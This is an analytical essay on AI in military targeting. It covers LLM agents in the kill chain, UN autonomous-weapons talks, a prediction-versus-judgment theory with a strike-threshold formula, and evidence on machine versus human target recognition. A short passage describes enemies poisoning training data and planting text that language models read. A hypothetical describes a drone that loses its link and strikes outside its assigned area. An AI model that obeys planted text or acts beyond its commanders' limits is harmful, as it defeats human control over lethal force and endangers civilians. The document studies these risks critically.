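*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the most detailed recent version of this criticism. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, uses "kill chain" to mean the steps that lead to a strike. Her concern is agents built on large language models. Such an agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, plans the steps, uses tools such as databases or drones, examines the results and repeats the process until it marks the task complete.

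The US military wants such software. In its January 2026 strategy, it promises to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, announced a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. It is less clear how much of this is already in use. Davidovic's main example is Lattice, a battle-management platform from the American company Anduril, and she says there is no public evidence that it is built around a language-model agent. She is therefore arguing about a design that armed forces are likely to adopt, and her paper contains no measurements of a deployed system.

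Suppose a commander says that a hostage is probably on one of several trucks and asks an AI agent to work out which. Programmers of older software had to decide in advance what it should look for and when it should alert a person. The agent chooses which cameras and drones to use. It may detect that three cameras picked up a little blue, the colour of the hostage's clothing, and rank the trucks accordingly. If its records show that tree shade altered the colour of a similar vehicle last time, it may accept lower confidence or send another sensor. It also decides when it has enough evidence to stop looking and when to ask a person. Davidovic describes this as a relocation of initiative from people to the machine.

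The agent also takes over much of the interpretation. If a drone's video shows four vehicles where a patrol has reported "a small convoy", the agent has to decide whether the difference matters. When a commander orders it to maintain air superiority over a sector, it breaks the order into smaller goals, such as watching for threats and coordinating interceptions, and reorders them when a new radar track appears. It also draws on its memory, so it may raise the threat rating of an area it rated low six hours ago because a similar radar pattern came before an ambush somewhere else. Each of these choices may be sensible, but together they determine what the officer sees.

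As a modest minimum standard, Davidovic proposes that human judgment should be a key part of an ordinary explanation of why the force struck one target rather than another. She compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police told her that he owned the right kind of gun but left out his alibi, which was on video. The prosecutor signed the charge, but the main explanation for the mistake is what the police chose to leave out. In the same way, an officer can examine a nomination carefully and still go wrong because of evidence the agent discarded.

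She considers the reply that people exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent. She accepts that people need not make every decision themselves, but thinks an agent that keeps revising its goals takes the outcome too far from anything the developers or the commander intended. Nor could a person supervise the agent in real time, because it would take too many steps too quickly to follow. The supervisor would need another AI tool to interpret the agent's behaviour, and would end up judging whether the software seemed to be working properly rather than whether the target should be struck.

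One difficulty with the prosecutor example is that the policeman is human, and commanders have always relied on human subordinates to select their evidence. If that never made a commander's decision empty, relying on software need not either. Davidovic's best answer is that a human analyst's selection is still a human judgment that the commander can question and the analyst can answer for. Neither is possible with an agent, because its reasoning is opaque and partly random. As a remedy, which she does not dwell on, analysts could examine the underlying evidence, including what the agent rejected, before a nomination reaches the officer, though this would take up much of the time the agent had saved.

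Other criticisms apply to simpler software too. Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of international law at Utrecht University, argues that decision-support systems turn qualitative questions into numbers. In the launcher example, the officer cannot tell from the figures on the screen whether four deaths would be excessive, but an estimate below the casualty threshold looks like permission to attack. The figures also omit anything the software has no data on, such as a family that moved into the warehouse the night before.

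However, an officer who has to write down an estimate of four deaths may take more care than one who merely feels that the risk is acceptable. The criticism holds for forces that approve an attack simply because the estimate is below the threshold, but it is much weaker where the commander has to explain separately why the target is worth the deaths.

Pre-sorted options can narrow a decision in a similar way. An officer who picks from Maven's ranked list of weapons is deciding how to strike, and may not be shown the option of waiting two hours until the warehouse workers have gone home. Designers could add a "wait" or "do not strike" option to the list, with its own estimate of civilian harm. This would take little work, but it would help only if commanders did not penalise officers who chose it.

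Skill is harder to restore. An analyst learns to tell a launcher from a crane by looking at thousands of images and getting some of them wrong. If software does the first search for ten years, new analysts will see mainly the images it has already marked and will be less able to notice what it missed. The officers who now check these systems learned the work without them. Forces could have trainees analyse images without software, as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. Evidence is needed to establish how quickly targeting staff lose the skill and how much practice would preserve it.

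These critics do not all want an additional signature. Dorsey and the legal scholar Marta Bo warned in 2024 that the pursuit of speed in decision support would come at the expense of civilians. Davidovic considers banning language-model agents from data fusion and battle management and rejects the idea as unrealistic. She wants:

- new methods of testing, including tests under real conditions and tests of people and software working together;
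- some safeguards in ordinary code that the language model cannot reinterpret;
- limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome, depending on whether its purpose is safety, responsibility, dignity or the stability of institutions.

She also wants governments to stop centring their safety policy on human judgment in parts of the targeting cycle where it has no real effect. She writes that a nominal sign-off there is "little more than window-dressing". She does not apply this to all AI, since she thinks human engagement can reduce the risks of some systems, such as object-recognition systems that identify targets for one-way attack drones. But her conclusion is a problem for anyone who wants a person to approve every attack in order to protect civilians, because requiring an approval that has no effect on the outcome may mainly reassure the government that requires it.

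### What governments have agreed

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The definition in the expert group's December 2025 draft covers only autonomous weapons, so Maven falls outside the talks as long as an officer approves each strike, even if the officer knows little or nothing about how the software chose the target.

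The definition also leaves out some weapons that find their own way to a target. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained on the last day of the September session that the exclusion for a "specific group of targets" covers a group that officers themselves have chosen, such as one particular enemy formation. A drone that is given only a class of target, such as tanks, and then picks individual ones would still count as an autonomous weapon.

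No recent version of the text would have required a person to approve each attack, but earlier ones were stricter. A November 2024 draft would have banned the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the ban had become a statement that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to comply with international law. Suggested measures included limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements.

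At the September session the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead. In the new order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Israel supported the change because people could easily read the old phrase as requiring continuous human control over the weapon. Britain said that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls a force might need. This broader idea of control includes a timer or map boundary programmed before launch. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because it read the draft as making clear that people exercised the control. Human Rights Watch unsuccessfully asked the group to apply "human" to both words.

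The group adopted its report by consensus. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) credits the report with affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. It also says that Russia, the United States and others succeeded in weakening the final text, which drops the references to ethical considerations, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

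Those deletions affect the arguments for human decisions. Without the reference to ethics, the text gives less support to the argument from dignity. An officer also finds it harder to foresee a weapon's effects, or to answer for them, if nobody has to make the weapon predictable or its actions traceable. States that consider existing law sufficient can reply that it already prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate. Russia went further at a preparatory meeting later in September, where it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript.

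Most governments disagree with Russia. By early September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, that called for negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons, the Turkish news outlet Anews reported. That vote does not show that all 163 want a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. The General Assembly's resolutions on such matters are not binding either. Opposition in the assembly has been small but powerful. In December 2025 only five states, including the United States, Russia and Israel, voted against a resolution to hold informal exchanges on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

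The convention's five-yearly review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision, and the proposal failed (WAMC, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of regulation that around 100 countries had backed.

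Early on 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument. The conference's president said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

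If the group cannot agree, supporters of a treaty could take the matter to the General Assembly. Anews reported that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots identified this option before the conference. A majority there could start negotiations without the consent of the United States or Russia, but could not make either country sign the resulting treaty.

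## The case for giving prediction to machines and judgment to people

The governments at the UN talks settled on the words "control and human judgment" without agreeing on what judgment consists of or which parts of an attack need it. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international relations and former US Navy intelligence officer, have proposed an answer in which machines estimate the facts about a target and people decide how much those facts matter. In their theory, an armed force that uses more AI will depend more on human judgment.

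### Four parts of a decision

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. For the launcher in the warehouse, the data are the drone footage, radar tracks and radio intercepts. Prediction fills in what the data leave out, such as that the shape under the roof is probably a launcher. Judgment ranks the possible outcomes by weighing how much it matters to destroy the launcher against how bad it would be to destroy a crane and kill its driver. The action is the strike or the order to wait.

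Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives an everyday example. Software can forecast the chance of rain, but it can't decide whether someone should take an umbrella. That depends on how much the person minds getting wet and how much of a nuisance the umbrella is.

Machine learning has made prediction cheaper, which raises the value of its complements, good data and clear judgment, just as cheaper bread leads people to buy more butter. The idea builds on a model that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017) present in *Prediction, Judgment and Uncertainty*. In the model, a person chooses between a risky action, whose payoff depends on the facts, and a safe action, whose payoff does not. They use "judgment" to mean working out what each outcome would be worth, which takes effort.

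Some tasks suit machines better than others. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort them by whether data are plentiful or sparse and whether the judgment is well defined or difficult:

- With plentiful data and well-defined judgment, machines have the advantage. Logistics and administration are the examples, such as reordering fuel filters when stocks run low.
- With sparse data and well-defined judgment, automation is risky. A weapon with a clear order to destroy tanks may fire on civilians or friendly troops because it has seen too few examples to tell them apart.
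- With plentiful data and difficult judgment, people and machines should work together. This covers much of intelligence and planning, where software can sort the reports but someone has to notice when they no longer bear on the mission.
- With sparse data and difficult judgment, people have the advantage, as in strategy and command.

Lindsay doubts that war often supplies the data. In his 2023 article he tests war against eight conditions that favour machine learning, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and finds that it meets few of them. One of the eight is clear feedback. A delivery company soon learns whether a parcel arrived, but a force may never learn whom a strike killed. Another is that the patterns to be learned change slowly. If AI speeds up war, as its advocates hope, the patterns it has learned will go out of date sooner.

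Goldfarb and Lindsay based this classification on economic reasoning and military history, and did not test it on military units. It also doesn't specify how much data counts as plentiful, so two officers could put the same task in different cells. Its main use is to get them to state which of the two conditions they think is missing.

### How sure is sure enough

The choice between a risky and a safe action gives a simple rule for a strike. Let p be the probability that the target is what it seems, V the value of a correct strike and C the harm from a wrong one. A strike gains V with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is pV − (1 − p)C. If holding fire has a value of zero, the commander should strike only if the expected value is positive, which means p must be greater than C/(C + V).

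Suppose a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, so V is 1 and C is 9. The bar is then 9/10, or 0.90. If C rises to 19, perhaps because peace talks opened this morning or the warehouse stands beside a neutral country's embassy, the bar rises to 19/20, or 0.95. If the software puts the probability at 0.92 in both cases, the commander should strike in the first and hold fire in the second. The machine supplies p, while people supply V and C, which vary with place and politics.

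The rule also shows why better prediction can make judgment more valuable. If the best available estimate is 0.70, the commander needn't decide whether C is 9 or 19, since the answer is no either way. Once the software can reach 0.92, the decision depends on which value is right.

V has to include the damage the launcher would do if it were left alone, since it may fire tomorrow. A third option is to keep watching before deciding. Suppose an hour's watching would reveal for certain whether the vehicle is a launcher, and there is a 50 percent chance that a real launcher would still be there afterwards. Waiting keeps half the value of a correct strike and avoids all the wrong ones. With V at 1 and C at 9, the threshold for striking at once rises from 0.90 to about 0.95. If the launcher is 90 percent likely to stay, the threshold is about 0.99. An officer whose screen offers only "approve" and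 "reject" may use a threshold that is too low because it ignores the option of waiting.

The formula fails in several ways, the most important being that it can conflict with the law. If a commander under heavy attack sets V at 9 and C at 1, the threshold falls to 0.10, and the formula would approve bombing a warehouse with a one-in-ten chance of holding a launcher. But the duties of distinction and precautions limit which strikes a commander may consider at all, however valuable the target. Even when p is 1, and the formula always approves the strike, the commander must still ask whether the four people who would die beside a real launcher are too many. An analyst could subtract those deaths from V, but would then have to value civilian lives in terms of launchers.

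Some values cannot be measured on a common scale. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, cites US defense secretary Robert McNamara's use of the "body count" in Vietnam as a historical failure caused by this problem. Enemy dead are easier to count than political progress is to measure, so a staff that needs a number may choose the wrong one to maximise.

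Judging strikes one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over a campaign. If a force carries out 1,000 strikes that each barely meet the 0.90 threshold, about 100 will be wrong. The commander values each correct strike at 1 and each wrong one at -9, so the net value is about zero. The true result may be worse, because an ally who forgave the first ten mistakes may abandon the force after the hundredth.

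The formula is still useful for checking what people already believe. An officer willing to strike when the probability of being right is 0.80 is treating a wrong strike as at most four times as bad as a correct one is good. She may not have realised this, and her commander may weigh the two outcomes differently.

### Judgment in advance and case by case

People don't have to set V and C again for every target, because rules of engagement, the orders that specify when a force may fire, fix much of the judgment before a mission starts. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine. Some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, so a developer could build the treatment into the software. But the right treatment for diabetes or depression depends on the patient.

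Lindsay's test for full automation is "if X then Y". People must be able to say in advance what should happen in situation X, and the machine must have enough data to recognise X when it occurs. The warship under missile attack usually meets both conditions, and the facts that make automatic fire reasonable there will not change in the next hour. Once the captain has decided to switch the gun to automatic, nobody needs to make a new judgment about each missile that follows.

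On land a rule can go out of date, as the judgment did in the Red Cross's example of the bus. If drones are allowed to attack any launcher on a certain valley road and refugees start using that road, the rule is wrong even though the drones recognise launchers as well as before. Somebody has to keep checking the assumptions behind a rule and be able to withdraw it.

Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that making judgments in advance also concentrates decisions at the top, because one commander's choice then applies to many cases. If that commander sets the casualty threshold too high, the mistake affects every strike. In an article that Georgia Tech (2026) republished, Lindsay writes that lax Israeli rules of engagement probably did more than automation bias to cause excessive civilian deaths in Gaza. If he is right, people made the judgments there and made them badly, which his division of labour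 would not have prevented.

When nobody can write an adequate rule, more of the decisions fall to junior staff. US Marine general Charles Krulak coined the phrase "strategic corporal" in the 1990s for a junior soldier whose choices have political consequences. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect such soldiers to need even more skill in future, because they will have to read a prediction, check whether the data behind it are sound, decide whether acting on it serves the mission, and sometimes reprogram the system. But spreading judgment so widely also lets more people block a decision, and it may leave nobody responsible for a strike because so many people share the responsibility.

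In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending mission command to machines, so that people exercise judgment in advance and machines have freedom to act locally. In mission command, which began in the Prussian army and which NATO has adopted, commanders state their purpose and limits and let subordinates work out the method. The usual phrase in the debate is "meaningful human control", which they take to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They object that this may need a continuous radio link, which an enemy can cut, and that it gives up the speed that forces want from autonomy. Under "meaningful human command", the machine would act on its own within the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and desired result.

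In their fictional example of a medical evacuation, a commander puts a wounded soldier in an uncrewed vehicle, chooses a partly covered route, and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey, the vehicle must report back with a recommendation. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 percent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, which doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves partway through the detour.

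Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success, and for an evacuation it probably is, but an attack would be different. Suppose a drone that has been ordered to stay in a valley loses its link and follows a launcher into the next town, because the commander's purpose was to stop missile attacks. The commander may not find out until after the strike, when it is too late to approve or refuse it. Forces that adopt this model for attacks would need some limits that software can never relax for the sake of the mission, and a safe default for a lost link, such as flying home.

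The example also blurs the division between prediction and judgment. The vehicle ranked reaching the hospital under cover above the 5 percent limit, and ranking outcomes is what Goldfarb and Lindsay mean by judgment. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines as it does between people, and they rely instead on testing, certification and training with the machines.

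### How enemies will respond

An enemy can respond to good prediction software by changing what it has to predict. Suppose an army hides ten launchers among 190 grain trucks and puts the same cover on all of them. The probability that any one vehicle is a launcher is then 0.05, far below the threshold, even though the software still recognises uncovered launchers just as well. Lindsay notes that Vietnamese decoys often misled Igloo White, a US system that fed intelligence into a central computer to direct air strikes on North Vietnamese supply lines during the Vietnam War.

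The computer scientist David Parnas raised a related problem in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel on computing for President Reagan's missile defence programme. As Lindsay recounts, Parnas argued that programmers have to make assumptions about enemy weapons, and the enemy can make some of those assumptions false on the day of battle. In slower wars, people repair the software during the fighting. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Parnas expected a missile war to last between 30 and 90 minutes, which is too short for such repairs. His argument is a reason not to assume that missile defence is always an easy case for automation. It applies less to a campaign of several weeks, in which a force can retrain its models between missions if it still employs people who can see what has gone wrong.

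Enemies can also poison a model's training data. If they slip in false examples, the model may learn to mistake a troop carrier for an ambulance. Language models can also be attacked through the text they read, since users steer them with text and an enemy may be able to plant some where the model will read it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that general-purpose models are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation.

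An enemy can attack the legitimacy of the strikes instead. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect adversaries to present more controversial targets and to try to change the norms that govern the use of force. Parking a launcher beside a school leaves p unchanged but makes a strike more dangerous to civilians and more politically damaging. If the attacker's allies disagree about whether the strike was justified, the enemy has gained something even though it lost the launcher. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022), the peer-reviewed version of the theory, predicts that wars fought with AI will involve significant uncertainty and "chronic controversy".

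Lindsay (2024) also warns, in *The More Dismal Science*, that sending machines into battle instead of soldiers may lead an enemy to attack civilians. A state that risks its soldiers shows that it is willing to suffer for its aims. Without that evidence, its enemy may attack civilians to find out how much the state would endure. Lindsay cites research by Erik Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh in which militants subjected to drone attacks carried out more terrorist attacks on civilians. He describes this as consistent with his explanation, but it also fits others, such as revenge or a shortage of military targets within reach. The drones had human pilots, so the finding is about fighting at no risk to oneself rather than about AI.

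### Whether judgment is still a human preserve

Goldfarb and Lindsay developed the theory when military AI mostly meant software that classified things. A planner can now ask a language model whether destroying a launcher is worth four civilian lives and receive a fluent argument for either answer. The model can also compare several plans and recommend one. If machines can do this, the theory's boundary between machine prediction and human judgment may be in the wrong place.

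Lindsay has kept to his position. In 2023 he wrote that generative AI, which produces text and images, still relies on statistical prediction. In the 2026 article he acknowledges that US forces used Anthropic's Claude with Maven in the war with Iran, but he credits decades of investment and the many people who keep such systems running. He writes that people have preferences, values and commitments about what happens in the world, while AI systems "intrinsically do not".

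Even if that is true, a machine can copy someone's values without having its own. Suppose a commander has struck targets at a probability of 0.92 and refused comparable ones at 0.88. By the formula, she treats a wrong strike as between seven and twelve times as bad as a correct one is good. Software could infer this from her record and apply it to the next thousand nominations, so her judgment would itself become something to predict. The software would fail in a new situation, where she would have changed her mind. But this limit depends on how unusual the case is, so it separates people from machines less clearly than Lindsay suggests.

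A planner at U.S. Forces Japan who used language models on a real campaign plan wrote in War on the Rocks that they made it much easier to draft and revise a coherent plan. They did not settle which objective should come first when the command could not achieve them all. This supports Goldfarb and Lindsay, although it is one headquarters' experience with models that change every few months. By contrast, an essay published by CSIS argues that the line between machine prediction and human judgment will increasingly blur. Lindsay's own article gives an example when it describes Claude as helping planners "decide on targets and priorities". Ranking targets by priority means estimating V, so an officer who accepts the ranking also accepts values she didn't set.

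Those values may come partly from the company that trained the model. In a preliminary ruling in March 2026, a federal judge halted the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and noted that the department could simply stop using Claude (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*). A military that changes suppliers may also change how its planning software weighs outcomes against each other, without anyone deciding that it should.

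Forces also lack a good way to check a machine's judgment. For example, a photograph taken after a strike cannot show whether four deaths were excessive. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, explains that operators can, at least in principle, check whether a classifier identified an enemy vehicle correctly, and retrain it if it did not. It describes a different challenge with language models that analyse intelligence and plan operations.

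Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who also write for the War College, think that many people defend human judgment out of wishful thinking. In an earlier essay, they ask whether an AI programmed to minimise human risk might make more compassionate decisions than a leader who merely takes its advice. They offer this as a possibility, and testing it would first require agreement on which decisions were compassionate. In *Beyond Belief*, Hill and Gerras (2024) rightly distinguish "we should not do it" from "we cannot do it", and the second claim has become harder to defend since 2020. Researchers have begun to study the choices that language models make in simulated crises. These studies provide some evidence about the models' judgment, but not about whether anyone should defer to it.

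The first claim can rest on the argument about responsibility. A court or an elected government can hold a commander, but not a model, to account for the choice of V and C. That is a reason to keep both in human hands even if a machine could propose better figures, though it does not depend on the cost of prediction.

The economic argument has a weakness, because in Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, prediction and judgment are complements only "as long as judgment is not too difficult". If an officer needs an hour to judge what a strike would be worth but has only 72 seconds, she may fall back on a default, such as approving any strike within the casualty threshold. Better predictions would then lead to more strikes without more judgment. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a better outcome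 "in a perfect world", where software takes over technical detail and people spend the time they save on larger questions, such as whether an attack is lawful.

A former senior US military official who worked on deploying AI in combat told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks of any conflict, a force exhausts its prepared list of targets and starts demanding new ones. The outlet found little evidence that the Pentagon was working to keep AI users' thinking sharp, or even monitoring how AI affected them. Goldfarb and Lindsay can explain why such efforts would be worthwhile, but their theory does not guarantee that a force under pressure for targets will make them.

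## Whether machines identify targets more accurately than people

Arkin's case for autonomous weapons and Goldfarb and Lindsay's case for machine prediction both assume that software can recognise targets well. How accurate it needs to be depends on how accurate people are without it, and people make serious mistakes.

### The human record

About half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, in which a force attacks somebody it wrongly believes to be an enemy, according to Lewis (2018), a military operations analyst at the US research organisation CNA. In collateral damage, the other main cause of civilian deaths, a force attacks the right target but also harms civilians nearby. Lewis's examples of misidentification include soldiers who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper who mistook a farmer in a ditch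 for a combatant. Soldiers also misidentify each other, and friendly fire accounted for 17 percent of US casualties in the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003.

These casualty figures don't give an error rate, because they leave out the times soldiers correctly held fire. The same number of casualties could result from soldiers being wrong once in ten decisions or once in ten thousand. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* draws on more than 2,000 real incidents and finds 12 pathways to civilian harm, but a collection of incidents includes only the failures, so it can't give an error rate either.

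On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, three men and seven children. US forces had watched one of the men, Ahmadi, from the air for eight hours. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021). Confirmation bias is the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Said found no violation of the law of war and described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people (Roll Call, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021).

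CBS News reported that the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but that nobody noticed at the time. Said pointed out that he had weeks to study data that the strike team had to analyse in hours (Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*). He also warned against generalising from a "very unique" strike, though Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his account raises questions about the methods behind the whole drone programme.

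The strike team did not use Maven. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts a Maven project member's later claim that the ten civilians would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. That is plausible for the child, because software that marks people might have drawn a box around a small figure that tired analysts missed. It is less plausible that Maven would have prevented the original mistake, because the team could clearly see a man and a car but was wrong about who the man was.

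In Kunduz, also in Afghanistan, the mistake was about location. On 3 October 2015 the crew of an AC-130 gunship meant to attack a building that insurgents controlled, but fired on a Doctors Without Borders trauma centre about 400 metres away. The attack killed 42 people (Garamone (2016), in *Centcom Commander*). U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) attributes the mistake to human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures, with fatigue and a high tempo as further causes. The Intercept (2016) reported that the crew had come under missile fire earlier in the mission, but that no gunfire was coming from the hospital. Hospital staff began calling US officials 11 minutes into the attack, which lasted about half an hour, according to Texas Public Radio (2016).

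As one remedy for the Kunduz mistake, US forces in Afghanistan began loading the no-strike list into aircraft systems before take-off, so that crews would depend less on messages in flight. Checking coordinates against a list needs no machine learning, and it addresses the mistake more directly than a better image classifier would.

People can also go wrong when all their evidence agrees. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a battle in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. After twenty hours of fighting, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gunners confirmed it. Ramos told them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded.

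Three sources that agree are stronger evidence than one only if they can be wrong independently. Suppose each source is right 80 percent of the time, and a group of figures is equally likely to be friendly or hostile before any report comes in. If the errors are independent and all three sources report "hostile", the chance that the figures are hostile is about 98 percent. But if the snipers and gunners saw what the intercepts had led them to expect, the chance stays close to 80 percent. Software that combined the same three reports would overestimate the chance in the same way unless its designers had allowed for the sources influencing one another. Ramos thinks a system that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision.

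People's accuracy can also improve. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan did more of its checking earlier, for instance by working out what normal civilian activity looked like in an area before an operation. Lewis reports that civilian casualties fell with no apparent harm to the missions. A fair study would therefore compare machines with people who have had time to prepare, as well as with exhausted crews.

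### The machine record

Early figures for Maven are mainly of historical interest. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after combat trials began, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. Kraus, reviewing a book on the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, though more than half of its detections were still wrong. During one raid, it detected a person in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed.

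Those accounts may not conflict, because "accuracy" can mean the share of real vehicles that the software finds or the share of the objects it marks as vehicles that are vehicles. A program that marks vehicles everywhere will do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

In more recent tests, researchers state the conditions. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested several models on photographs of 18 kinds of military vehicle. Without special training, the best model correctly identified 88.5 percent of the vehicles in clear pictures, and the worst identified 31 percent. One model that scored 81 percent on clear pictures lost about 22 percentage points when vertical bars hid around 80 percent of the picture, and 60 points when streaks of simulated rain hid the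 same amount.

Retraining only the final stage of one model on military pictures raised its score on clear images from 55.6 to 88 percent. Its average accuracy across all amounts of simulated snow, from none to complete cover, rose only from about 30 to about 32 percent. A buyer who saw only the clear-image score would overestimate how much the software had improved.

Real camouflage also lowers scores. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines finding a vehicle with naming it correctly, the detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting or special coatings. Most of the photographs were close-ups with the vehicle plainly visible, so the difficulty lay in telling one type from another. The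 types included the American M1A2 tank and the Russian T-90. Adding training pictures with computer-generated camouflage raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, which recovered less than half of the loss.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 289 images of vehicles cut from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model classified 81 percent of the images correctly in one video, 88 percent in another and 45 percent in the third, depending on the video's quality. The researchers did not give the model special training, because they were studying how to find its errors rather than trying to build the best classifier.

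Targets in the sky are not always easier to detect. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compares systems that detect drones in thermal images. On one collection of images, 3 percent of detections were false when the detector had been trained on images from the same collection, but 76 percent were false when it had been trained on images from elsewhere. Some of the images and labels had flaws, which makes the comparison less reliable.

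None of these tests reports how people did on the same images, so we can't tell whether an analyst would have got more or less than 45 percent right on the worst Ukrainian video. Manufacturers and soldiers also quote hit rates for AI-guided drones, such as the rise from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent in War Room (2025), but those rates measure aim rather than identification.

### Why scores fall outside the test

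A model learns whatever separates the categories in its training pictures, including features unrelated to the object. If most photographs of one tank show it on a parade ground, the model treats tarmac as evidence of that tank. Stein and colleagues call such cues visual shortcuts. Detectors also rely on a vehicle's outline, which foliage and netting break up. Multi-spectral camouflage changes the surface but leaves most of the shape alone, and it lowered the score much less than foliage and netting did.

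A wall can hide half a tank and leave the other half clear, while snow slightly obscures every part. In the Dutch tests, rain shifted one model's attention from the vehicle to the background. Rubble probably causes both problems, since it hides large parts of a vehicle and surrounds the rest with broken shapes.

A standard classifier can misidentify new equipment because it chooses from a fixed list. If it was trained on 18 types of vehicle, it will label a nineteenth as one of those 18 unless its designers have allowed it to answer "unknown". In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that Maven's algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that its developers gathered new images and retrained them overnight. Radar works through cloud, but radar recognition has similar problems. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic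 Target Recognition* (2025) lists changes in a target's pose, unfamiliar sensors, partial concealment and electronic jamming among the conditions a radar recogniser must withstand.

Enemies also create new conditions on purpose. In a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, eight Marines tried to get past a system trained to detect Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree, and the system detected none of them (Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*). A human sentry would surely have noticed a moving cardboard box. People fall for decoys too, but a trick that fools one soldier may not fool another, whereas one that fools a model is likely to work on every weapon that carries the same version. Developers can also send repairs to every copy at once.

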